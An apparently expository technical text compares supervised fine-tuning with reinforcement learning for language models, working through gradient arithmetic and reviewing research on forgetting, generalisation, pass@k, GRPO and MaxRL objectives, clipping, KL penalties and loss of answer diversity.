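The earlier policy chooses A with probability 0.2, and A earns 1 while B earns 0. When the policy chooses A, the parameter for A increases by 0.8 times the step size. Training on an example that lists A as the right answer gives the same update.

The two updates differ in how often they occur. The dataset supplies A every time, while the policy samples it one time in five, so the policy's average update is 0.16. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use this to rewrite supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. On average, training on a label has the same effect as sampling answers from the model and giving a reward of 1/p whenever it produces the labelled answer, where p is the probability of that answer. In the example the reward is 5, since 0.2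 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.8. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, the reward would be a million.

### Copying the data or finding the best action

Suppose a dataset contains A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model chooses A with probability p. The average update from cross-entropy is 0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p, so training stops when p = 0.7, which matches the data.

Now let the policy choose, and pay 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The numbers look the same, but each one now counts only as often as the policy chooses that action, so the average update is

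p × 0.7(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.3p = 0.4p(1 − p)

This slope is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the policy moves towards always choosing A. At p = 0.9, cross-entropy lowers the probability of A with a slope of −0.2, while the reward still raises it with a slope of 0.036. A policy that matched the data would earn 0.58 on average, and one that always chose A would earn 0.70.

With a suitable reward, maximising the reward and minimising the loss have the same optimum. Suppose the reward for each action is the logarithm of its share of the data, −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B, plus a bonus for entropy, which is how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy then chooses A 70% of the time. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) derived a reward of this kind for data that follow a bell curve. It is the negative squared distance from the observed value,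 scaled down when the data are noisier.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning penalise mistakes differently. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference through the KL divergence, which changes when its two distributions swap places. Supervised fine-tuning averages the mismatch over answers from the data, so the penalty is large when the model gives little probability to something in the data. Reinforcement learning averages it over the model's own answers, so the penalty is large when the model produces something the target distribution makes unlikely. If the model can match the target exactly, both methods reach the same point. If it cannot, supervised fine-tuning spreads probability to cover everything in the data, while reinforcement learning may settle on one part of it.

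### Rewards do not contain the right answer

Suppose the right answer has a probability of one in a million. With a label, the slope of log p with respect to the answer's score is 1 − p, or 0.999999. The slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p), or about 0.000001. A correct sample would produce an update of nearly full size, but only one sample in a million is correct. With 64 samples per batch, about one batch in 15,600 contains a correct answer.

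*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simple classifier in which several outputs can express the same answer. For a given input, the reward update that favours the right meaning is the label update multiplied by the probability the model already gives to that meaning. Reinforcement learning is therefore slow where the model is nearly always wrong, and close to supervised learning where it is nearly always right.

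Labels have a drawback of their own, which is that they also specify things nobody cares about. Suppose a model answers "4" to a sum with probability 0.5, "four" with probability 0.3, and something wrong with probability 0.2. The dataset happens to contain "four". Both forms are correct, so a reward pays 1 for either. The updates to the three scores are:

| Answer | Probability | Update from the label "four" | Average update from the reward |
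|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.10 |
| "four" | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.06 |
| wrong | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.16 |

The label pushes down one correct answer harder than it pushes down the wrong ones. Together, the two correct forms gain 0.2 from the label and 0.16 from the reward, which is 0.2 times the 0.8 probability of being right. Liang and colleagues showed that fitting a teacher's preferred wording can make their classifier forget an earlier task, even when every example is correct. With rewards and exact gradients, it forgets nothing. Their proof covers a linear model with two possible meanings, so it shows that this can happen, but not how much it matters in a language model.

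### Adding ten to every reward

Adding 10 to a loss doesn't change its gradient, since the slope of a constant is zero. Adding 10 to a reward doesn't change the average gradient either, but it changes every sample's estimate, because the reward multiplies the slope. If A earns 11 and B earns 10, instead of 1 and 0, the estimates still average 0.16, but their variance rises from 0.10 to about 18.7. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient then takes 72,900 samples instead of 400.

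The trainer can't tell whether an answer with a reward of 10 was good without knowing what the alternatives would have earned. A baseline fixes this by subtracting any constant added to all the rewards. Supervised fine-tuning needs no baseline because its examples are already correct.

### The printed loss

Training software prints the loss as it runs. In supervised learning, a falling loss on new data means a better fit, but in policy-gradient training a falling loss doesn't show that the policy is improving. The table gives the average loss for the two-action policy, with the original rewards of 1 and 0, as the policy improves.

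| Probability of A, which is also the average reward | Cross-entropy with A as the label | Policy-gradient loss, no baseline | Policy-gradient loss, average reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Cross-entropy falls throughout training. Without a baseline, the policy-gradient loss rises while the policy's reward nearly doubles, then falls. With a baseline, it falls at first and later rises, although the policy keeps improving. OpenAI's chapter explains that this "loss" is used only because its gradient, at the current parameters and on data from the current policy, is the negative of the gradient of the average reward. The chapter advises ignoring the loss value and watching the average reward.

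A single gradient step changes the policy, so the batch no longer comes from the current one, and further steps on it can do harm. With rewards of 11 for A and 10 for B and no baseline, a batch of four samples consists entirely of B 41% of the time. Repeated descent on that batch pushes the probability of B towards 1, which takes the loss from 2.23 towards zero but lowers the average reward from 10.2 towards 10. Supervised learning routinely passes over the same data several times, but policy-gradient methods have to keep collecting new answers or limit how far the policy moves on old ones.

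### Forgetting old skills

Training a language model on a new task often damages abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause this. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Supervised fine-tuning used labelled answers, while reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the training settings affect the result, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six tests of older abilities. As scores on the new task rose, the older scores barely changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

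Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning both in training on the model's own answers and in pushing down wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that gives weight 1 to the model's own correct answers and ignores the rest, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on answers the model wrote itself. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. SimPO, which uses wrong answers as negative examples but takes all its answers from outside sources, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers rather than the penalty for wrong ones.

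They also found that the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, a network had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so there were many perfect sets of labels. When the researchers trained the network with an ordinary loss on the perfect labels closest to its original tendencies, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

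*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concluded that training on the model's own answers is what protects its older abilities. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the answers came from the current model, refreshed at every pass through the data, or from a reinforcement learning run, but answers generated once by the starting model were not enough.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (November 2026) dispute that the answers need to come from the model. Their reply, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran earlier comparisons with smaller step sizes and batches. On a tool-use task with a 7-billion-parameter model, one supervised setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the best setting for that task, but kept 9.27 points more on older abilities. In another experiment, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially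 none of the older abilities. Researchers who choose settings by the new task's score alone tend to pick settings that cause the most forgetting.

This explains at least part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the settings and still found a gap. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers without rewards. The match they found with GRPO comes from one setting. Their tool-use test has only 97 questions, which they used both to choose the settings and to report the scores.

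Forgetting can be severe when nothing is done to prevent it. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on long maths solutions, its score for following instructions fell from 78.1 to 33.5. They then changed the loss so that a token's gradient disappears once its probability is more than 28% higher than in a recent copy of the model. With this change, the instruction-following score fell only to 69.8, and the average on maths tests was 35.9, compared with 36.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. The training answers still came from a dataset, so limiting how quickly the model changed was enough to preserve most of the skill.

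Together these results suggest that forgetting depends mainly on how far training pulls the model from its earlier behaviour. Learning from its own answers limits that distance automatically, and a careful step size or a cap on changes can also limit it. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old skills than a supervised one, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. The internal structures that handled the old task changed less in the reinforcement learning model. KL divergence may therefore predict forgetting well in some settings without causing it.

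### Coping with changed rules

Generalisation, unlike forgetting of old tasks, concerns how a model handles new versions of the task it was trained on. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". Other tests changed only the images, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

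Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and had the same amount of computation. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, on the changed versions. For the "left" and "right" tests, these are the rates of correct single steps.

| Changed version | Start | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
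| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| "Left" and "right", text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| "Left" and "right", images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red suits, images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Other cities, images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on every changed version, while reinforcement learning improved it on all of them, though by only 3 or 4 points on the new card values. However, only the reinforcement learning setup let the model try again after feedback from a checker on what was wrong, and the model generalised less when it had only one attempt. Reinforcement learning also failed entirely when Chu and colleagues applied it to the original model without supervised fine-tuning. That model's rambling answers gave the checker nothing to score, which is another example of the problem of rare success.

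Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that this experiment did not use long reasoning in its training examples. They trained models on about 20,000 maths problems with full reasoning from a stronger model, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass, the models were better at maths but had gained little elsewhere and had lost some skills. After eight passes, most scores had recovered and passed those of the original model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, although it had trained only on maths. It also improved on both tests when trained on solutions to Countdown puzzles instead.

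The gains depended on the data and the model. Training on solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of uneven quality, cut the same model's programming score to 20.4%. Weaker models gained little and mostly learned to write at length. Training on long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their results show that supervised fine-tuning can generalise, but not which method generalises better. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting, but one supervised Qwen3 model, taught by a larger Qwen3 model, beat the reinforcement learning models on the science questions. A Gemma model with the same teacher forgot much more, presumably because the teacher's answers were less like its own.

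This advice on long training is in tension with that of Joshi and colleagues, who recommend gentler training and stopped after two passes. Part of the difference is that Ren and colleagues began with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and so had less to lose. They recommend long training for acquiring a skill that carries over to other subjects, and it may do more harm to a finished assistant that has to keep its existing skills.

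Wu and colleagues instead changed the supervised loss to resemble a reward. They multiplied each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, treating that probability as a constant. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, the update follows the gradient of the token's probability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning follows the gradient of its logarithm. In the two-action example, the update becomes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the average reward gradient without sampling noise. They trained five models on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions and averaged each model's scores on five maths tests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 15.9 before training, 18.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 with the new loss. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.3, 23.6 and 37.2.

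These gains are large, but the data probably favour the method. It gives little weight to tokens the model finds unlikely, and in data of uneven quality many of those tokens are mistakes. It also loses the main strength of labels, because the update for an answer with a probability of one in a million is again about 0.000001. *InfoSFT* (2026) gives more weight to tokens with middling probability, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting.

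### Solving more problems with many attempts

Reinforcement learning may raise a model's average score while shrinking the range of problems it can solve at all. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured that range with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these to 90% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 32.5% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 56%, because the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 128 attempts drops to about 12%.

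Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the models they started from when k was small, but worse when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 before the training than after it. During one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell. Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems solved in one test set. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

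The table of updates for "4" and "four" suggests one cause. The reward raises the score of the more common correct answer by 0.10 and that of the less common one by 0.06, which widens the gap between them. This is consistent with what Ba and colleagues found, that GRPO improved first answers more than it improved the best of many answers.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning as then practised only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested. This fits the difference between a label and a reward, since a label can contain something the model would almost never produce. Supervised data do not guarantee variety, however. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes a loss of variety to small, curated datasets,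 whose dominant patterns the model overfits. The conclusion about reinforcement learning also comes from open models of 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so it does not show what longer training on larger models can achieve.

Later work suggests that the narrowing is partly a side effect of how the training data arrive. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with a fixed set of problems, the model's changing abilities determine which ones it learns from. In GRPO, a problem gives no gradient if all sampled answers succeed or all fail. The model's behaviour on problems it has mastered can therefore drift, with no correction until it starts to fail them.

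To isolate this effect, they saved the above-average answers from GRPO runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model on them with an ordinary supervised loss. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The shuffled copy lost less of what it had learned in all six combinations of model and subject, and had a higher pass@64 in five. The effect was largest in maths with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where pass@64 was 59.4 for the shuffled copy and 51.9 for the ordered one. On logic puzzles, the ordered copy did slightly better on both pass@1 and pass@64.

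Shen and colleagues added a second term to GRPO, the average log-probability of correct answers saved from earlier in the run, so that the model keeps training on them. This term is a supervised loss on answers that the model wrote itself. With it, the models matched or beat standard GRPO on first attempts and solved considerably more problems when allowed many attempts.

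## What do the reinforcement learning methods used on language models optimise?

In most reinforcement learning on language models, the trainer repeatedly picks a prompt, has the model write several answers, and marks each one right or wrong, usually with a program that checks a final number or runs a set of tests. It then gives each answer a weight and moves the parameters along the weighted average of the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities. This is the score-function estimator with a free choice of weights. Designers usually present that choice as a way to reduce noise, but it also determines the objective, as Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

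### From weights to an objective

Let p be the probability that the model answers a certain prompt correctly. The trainer samples M answers, and an answer's weight depends only on whether it is right and on how many of the other answers are right. When s of the others are right, a right answer has weight b_s and a wrong one has weight a_s. Averaging the weight times the slope of the log-probability over all possible answers gives

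b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p

because the probabilities of the right answers add up to p and those of the wrong answers to 1 − p. Only the gap between the two weights matters. Averaging the gap over the possible values of s leaves a number that depends on p alone, which we can call h′(p). The average update is h′(p) ∇p, and by the chain rule that is the gradient of some function h(p). The method therefore climbs the average of h(p) over the prompts.

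Plain REINFORCE gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. The gap is always 1, so h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages over the right ones. If K of the M answers are right, each right answer has a weight of M/K, so a success counts for more when successes are rare. The gap in weight between right and wrong answers averages (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, where p is the probability of a right answer. As M grows, this approaches 1/p, the slope of log p. Davis and Recht point out that a trainer can target log p exactly by sampling until a fixed number of right answers appears, which takes a long time on hard prompts.

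GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and p is the probability of a right answer, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). *SPPO* (2026) gives the resulting weights as √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. At p = 0.1 they are 3 and −0.33. The gap between the two weights is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2 arcsin √p.

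### Hard prompts and easy prompts

The slope h′(p) determines how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another. The rows for 16 answers come from calculating the averages above for a group of 16.

| Method | h(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | log p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
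| Rejection sampling, 16 answers | close to log p | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 10.05 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | close to 2 arcsin √p | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

With REINFORCE, raising the model's success rate p on one prompt from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it on another from 90% to 91%. If the objective is log p, it counts as much as raising it on another from 50% to 100%, because both double p. GRPO gives small improvements on hard prompts a weight between these two, but the weight rises again on easy prompts, so a small improvement counts as much at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.1. Small groups reduce these differences in weight, since a group of 16 answers usually contains no right one when p = 0.01.

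The parameter update also depends on ∇p, which is p(1 − p) when p is the sigmoid of a single score. At p = 0.01, the average gradient on that score is 0.0099 with REINFORCE, 0.0995 with GRPO and 0.99 when maximising log p. A labelled example also gives 0.99, so maximising log p would produce updates as large as supervised ones from rewards alone, if the trainer could sample enough answers to find a correct one.

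GRPO's push on the score is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of right answers, and is largest at p = 0.5. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds the same maximum by counting pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A group of 16 has 64 such pairs when 8 answers are right and 15 when only one is. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats GRPO's division by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size, much like the division in Adam.

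### Does the choice of h matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h to p itself. On a single prompt, every increasing h has its maximum in the same place. On many prompts, a model flexible enough to answer them all correctly would reach p = 1 on each one under any such h. They compare the choice to that between log loss and hinge loss, two standard surrogates for accuracy in classification. Which of those works better varies from task to task.

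The argument is weaker when raising the success rate on one prompt lowers it on another. For example, the parameters might be able to reach success rates of 90% and 1% on two prompts, or 70% and 10%, but nothing better.

| Success rates | Average of p | Average of 2 arcsin √p | Average of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 1% | 0.455 | 1.349 | −2.36 |
| 70% and 10% | 0.400 | 1.313 | −1.33 |

REINFORCE and GRPO would lead to the lopsided pair, and log p to the more even one.

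Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, studies a related case, in which the model cannot yet tell certain prompts apart and so must give them the same answer probabilities. Suppose there are eight such prompts, and the right answer is A for five of them, B for one and C for two. The average of p and GRPO's objective are both highest when the model always answers A. The average of log p is highest when the probabilities match the true proportions of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, as in cross-entropy training. Fan proves that, apart from rescaling, the logarithm is the only function h with this property. Rejection sampling with groups of eight gives about 73%, 1% and 26%, nearly eliminating B.

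Losing B matters because the model can no longer sample it later, when it has learned to tell the prompts apart. Fan looked for this loss in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 maths problems, 150 steps of GRPO raised the accuracy of single answers from 51.5% to 55.7%. Pass@16 stayed at 83.6%, and on a harder set of competition problems it fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. The accuracy of majority votes over 16 answers fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.8%. GRPO had mostly concentrated probability on answers the model was already likely to give, including wrong ones. These results come from one small model and a short run, but they agree with what Yue and colleagues found in larger models.

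### Maximum likelihood from rewards

The main experimental case for the logarithm comes from Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k answers are all wrong, which is 1 minus pass@k. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE uses only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

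MaxRL averages over the right answers only, as rejection sampling does. With N answers per prompt, its average update provably follows exactly the first N terms of the series for log p. More samples make REINFORCE less noisy, and in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p. With a baseline added, MaxRL's code differs from GRPO's in one line, where MaxRL divides by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation of its rewards.

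Tajwar and colleagues first used an image classification task where ordinary cross-entropy training is possible. They gave a network a reward of 1 for naming the right class. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting accuracy, while MaxRL came close to cross-entropy once it had enough samples. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports that GRPO performed between REINFORCE and exact maximum likelihood in a similar comparison.

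They then trained a small network on a million mazes. MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze beat GRPO with 128, and with 4 attempts it beat REINFORCE with 128. They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four tests, and in seven of eight comparisons it had a higher pass@k than both the starting model and the GRPO model. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as sample-efficient as GRPO.

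Other researchers are less sure that the logarithm causes the gains. *ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference between the same weights and GRPO's in early runs, though those runs were not a controlled comparison. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, sets out a family of objectives with slope p^(−γ), where γ = 0 is REINFORCE and γ = 1 is log p. When one answer in 16 is right, REINFORCE multiplies that answer's slope by 1/16, while MaxRL uses it in full. MaxRL therefore takes a larger step from a single lucky answer, which helps on hard prompts but adds noise. If two methods share a learning rate, the one with longer steps may perform better for that reason alone. Zheng would compare them at equal step lengths and choose γ by the metric that matters and by the noise, which gives no special reason to prefer γ = 1. His argument is mathematical and doesn't overturn the experiments, but it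 suggests that the gains shouldn't be assumed to hold in other training settings until someone repeats the experiments with equal step lengths.

### Training for many attempts

If a user can draw several answers and check them, pass@k is a natural objective. It corresponds to h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, whose slope is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). For k = 8 the slope is 7.5 at p = 0.01 and 3.8 at p = 0.1, but only 0.06 at p = 0.5. Once a model solves a prompt half the time, eight attempts almost always include a success, so raising p further adds little.

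*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives weights for n answers that produce an unbiased estimate of this gradient for any k up to n. Wrong answers also get a positive weight when other answers in the group are right. With 16 answers and k = 8, if only one answer is right, it has a weight of 0.5 and each wrong answer has a weight of 0.23. If eight are right, the weight of the wrong answers rises to almost that of the right ones, and the group hardly changes the model.

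The experiments used open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The scores in the table are percentages on held-out problems after training for pass@1 or pass@8.

| Model and task | pass@1, trained for pass@1 | pass@1, trained for pass@8 | pass@16, trained for pass@1 | pass@16, trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, maths | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
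| Llama 3.1, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2, ARC-AGI-1 (easy subset) | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |

On maths and programming, training for pass@8 lowered single-answer scores by 1.5 to 4 points compared with training for pass@1, but raised scores over 16 attempts by 6 to 11 points. The result was different on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, because the models almost never solved one at the start. Training for pass@1 stalled there, while training for pass@8 improved both scores, which Walder and Karkhanis attribute to better exploration. They also trained a model for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards. It did better than the pass@1 baseline at every k above 1 and no worse on single answers.

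### Partial credit

Changing the reward can also help with hard prompts. A program that passes seven of ten tests could earn 0.7 instead of nothing. The objective is then the average share of tests passed, which no longer depends only on p.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards with and without partial credit on three models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Partial credit sped up early training with GRPO but didn't raise the final scores. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 40.9% on a single attempt with partial credit and 40.6% without it. Over 16 attempts, it scored 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% without it. Qwen3-4B scored about 2 percentage points lower with partial credit on both measures.

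Partial credit supplied more information, since 47% of programs in the groups that produced an update had scores strictly between 0 and 1. But the scores did not reliably measure how close a program was to being correct. A crude brute-force program can pass many tests, and a nearly correct one can fail most of them because of a small bug. When no program in a group was fully correct, the updates from partly correct programs pointed in different directions and tended to cancel. Li and colleagues also tried partial credit for the first third of training and the strict reward afterwards. That model scored 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as with the strict reward throughout.

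### Clipping

Writing answers is the expensive part of the loop, so trainers often take several steps on each batch. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, does this with an importance ratio ρ. This is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. PPO, and GRPO after it, maximise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

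where A is the advantage and clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage stops adding to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. An answer with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If that answer's probability rises instead, the minimum picks the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes it back down.

For the two-action policy and its unlucky batch of four Bs, clipping removes the gradient towards B once B's probability reaches 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96.

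At the first step on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing and the average update is still the gradient of h(p). Li and colleagues took one step per batch, so the clip never took effect. On later steps, clipping replaces the objective with a surrogate that goes flat once the ratio reaches a limit. This doesn't cap how far the model moves, because updates on other answers change the same parameters and can push an answer's probability past the limit. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that training with neither the ratio nor the clip is stable in some settings and unstable in others.

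### The KL penalty

Many methods also charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that existed before reinforcement learning began. Write a(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, q(y) for the trained model's, and β for the size of the charge. The objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/a(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence of q from a. The best q follows from rearranging. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into

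J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (a(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The quantity a(y) e^(r(y)/β) would be a probability if it summed to 1 over all answers. Call its sum Z and divide by it to get p*(y) = a(y) e^(r(y)/β)/Z. Then

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p*)

Z doesn't depend on q, so J is largest when the KL divergence is zero. That happens at q = p*, the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled.

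For right-or-wrong rewards, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, which raises the success rate on a prompt from 1% to 7%, from 10% to 45%, from 50% to 88%, or from 90% to 98.5%. Prompts that the reference model rarely gets right therefore stay hard, however long training lasts. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the same β has different effects on different models. Reaching 90% correct needs β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

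When the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, the penalty also limits how far training can exploit that model's errors. Some trainers leave the penalty out when a reliable checker provides the reward. According to *ARMOR* (2026), DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO, drops it and sets separate upper and lower clip limits. A very small penalty may have little effect. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* tested a coefficient of 0.001 on Countdown with one step per batch, and the reward still crashed to zero at around step 900. A larger coefficient might have delayed or prevented the crash.

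### Which right answers survive

No objective built on p depends on how the model divides its probability among different right answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that any policy with all its probability on right answers is a stationary point, whether it always gives the same answer or varies. A model that always answers "4" and one that answers "4" and "four" equally often both get a reward of 1, and the gradient is zero for both.

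In theory, the KL penalty breaks the tie. As β shrinks towards zero, p* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. If the reference model gave "4" a probability of 0.5 and "four" 0.3, they end up with 0.625 and 0.375. Dymetman shows that this limit is the closest fully correct distribution to the reference model.

A real model may be unable to represent that distribution, and then a small β can make the loss of variety worse. Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly. The answers are sequences of three tokens drawn from {0, 1, 2}, and an answer is right if its first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses each token using only the previous one, so it cannot check the match, but it can learn to repeat one token. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Different parameter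 values would have brought the model much closer to the ideal distribution but produced more wrong answers, which a small β penalises more than lost variety. Large language models can represent far more distributions, so the example demonstrates the mechanism without showing how strong it is in practice.

### Losing the best answer

Training with graded rewards can also make the best answer rarer while the average reward rises. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage collapse. Suppose a model gives the best answer, with reward 1, a probability of 0.17 and a decent answer, with reward 0.9, a probability of 0.5. It spreads the rest thinly over many answers with reward 0, so the average reward is 0.62. The gradient for each answer's score is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.17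 × 0.38 = 0.065 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 for the decent one. The decent answer's score rises so much faster that the best answer's probability falls, which makes the best answer's gradient even smaller.

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can make the best answer exponentially rare during training even as it steadily raises the reward. In their example, which has a single prompt, the starting model needs at most six tries on average to produce the best answer. Once that answer has become rare, recovering it takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. It cannot happen on a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, because the average reward is then the probability of a best answer.

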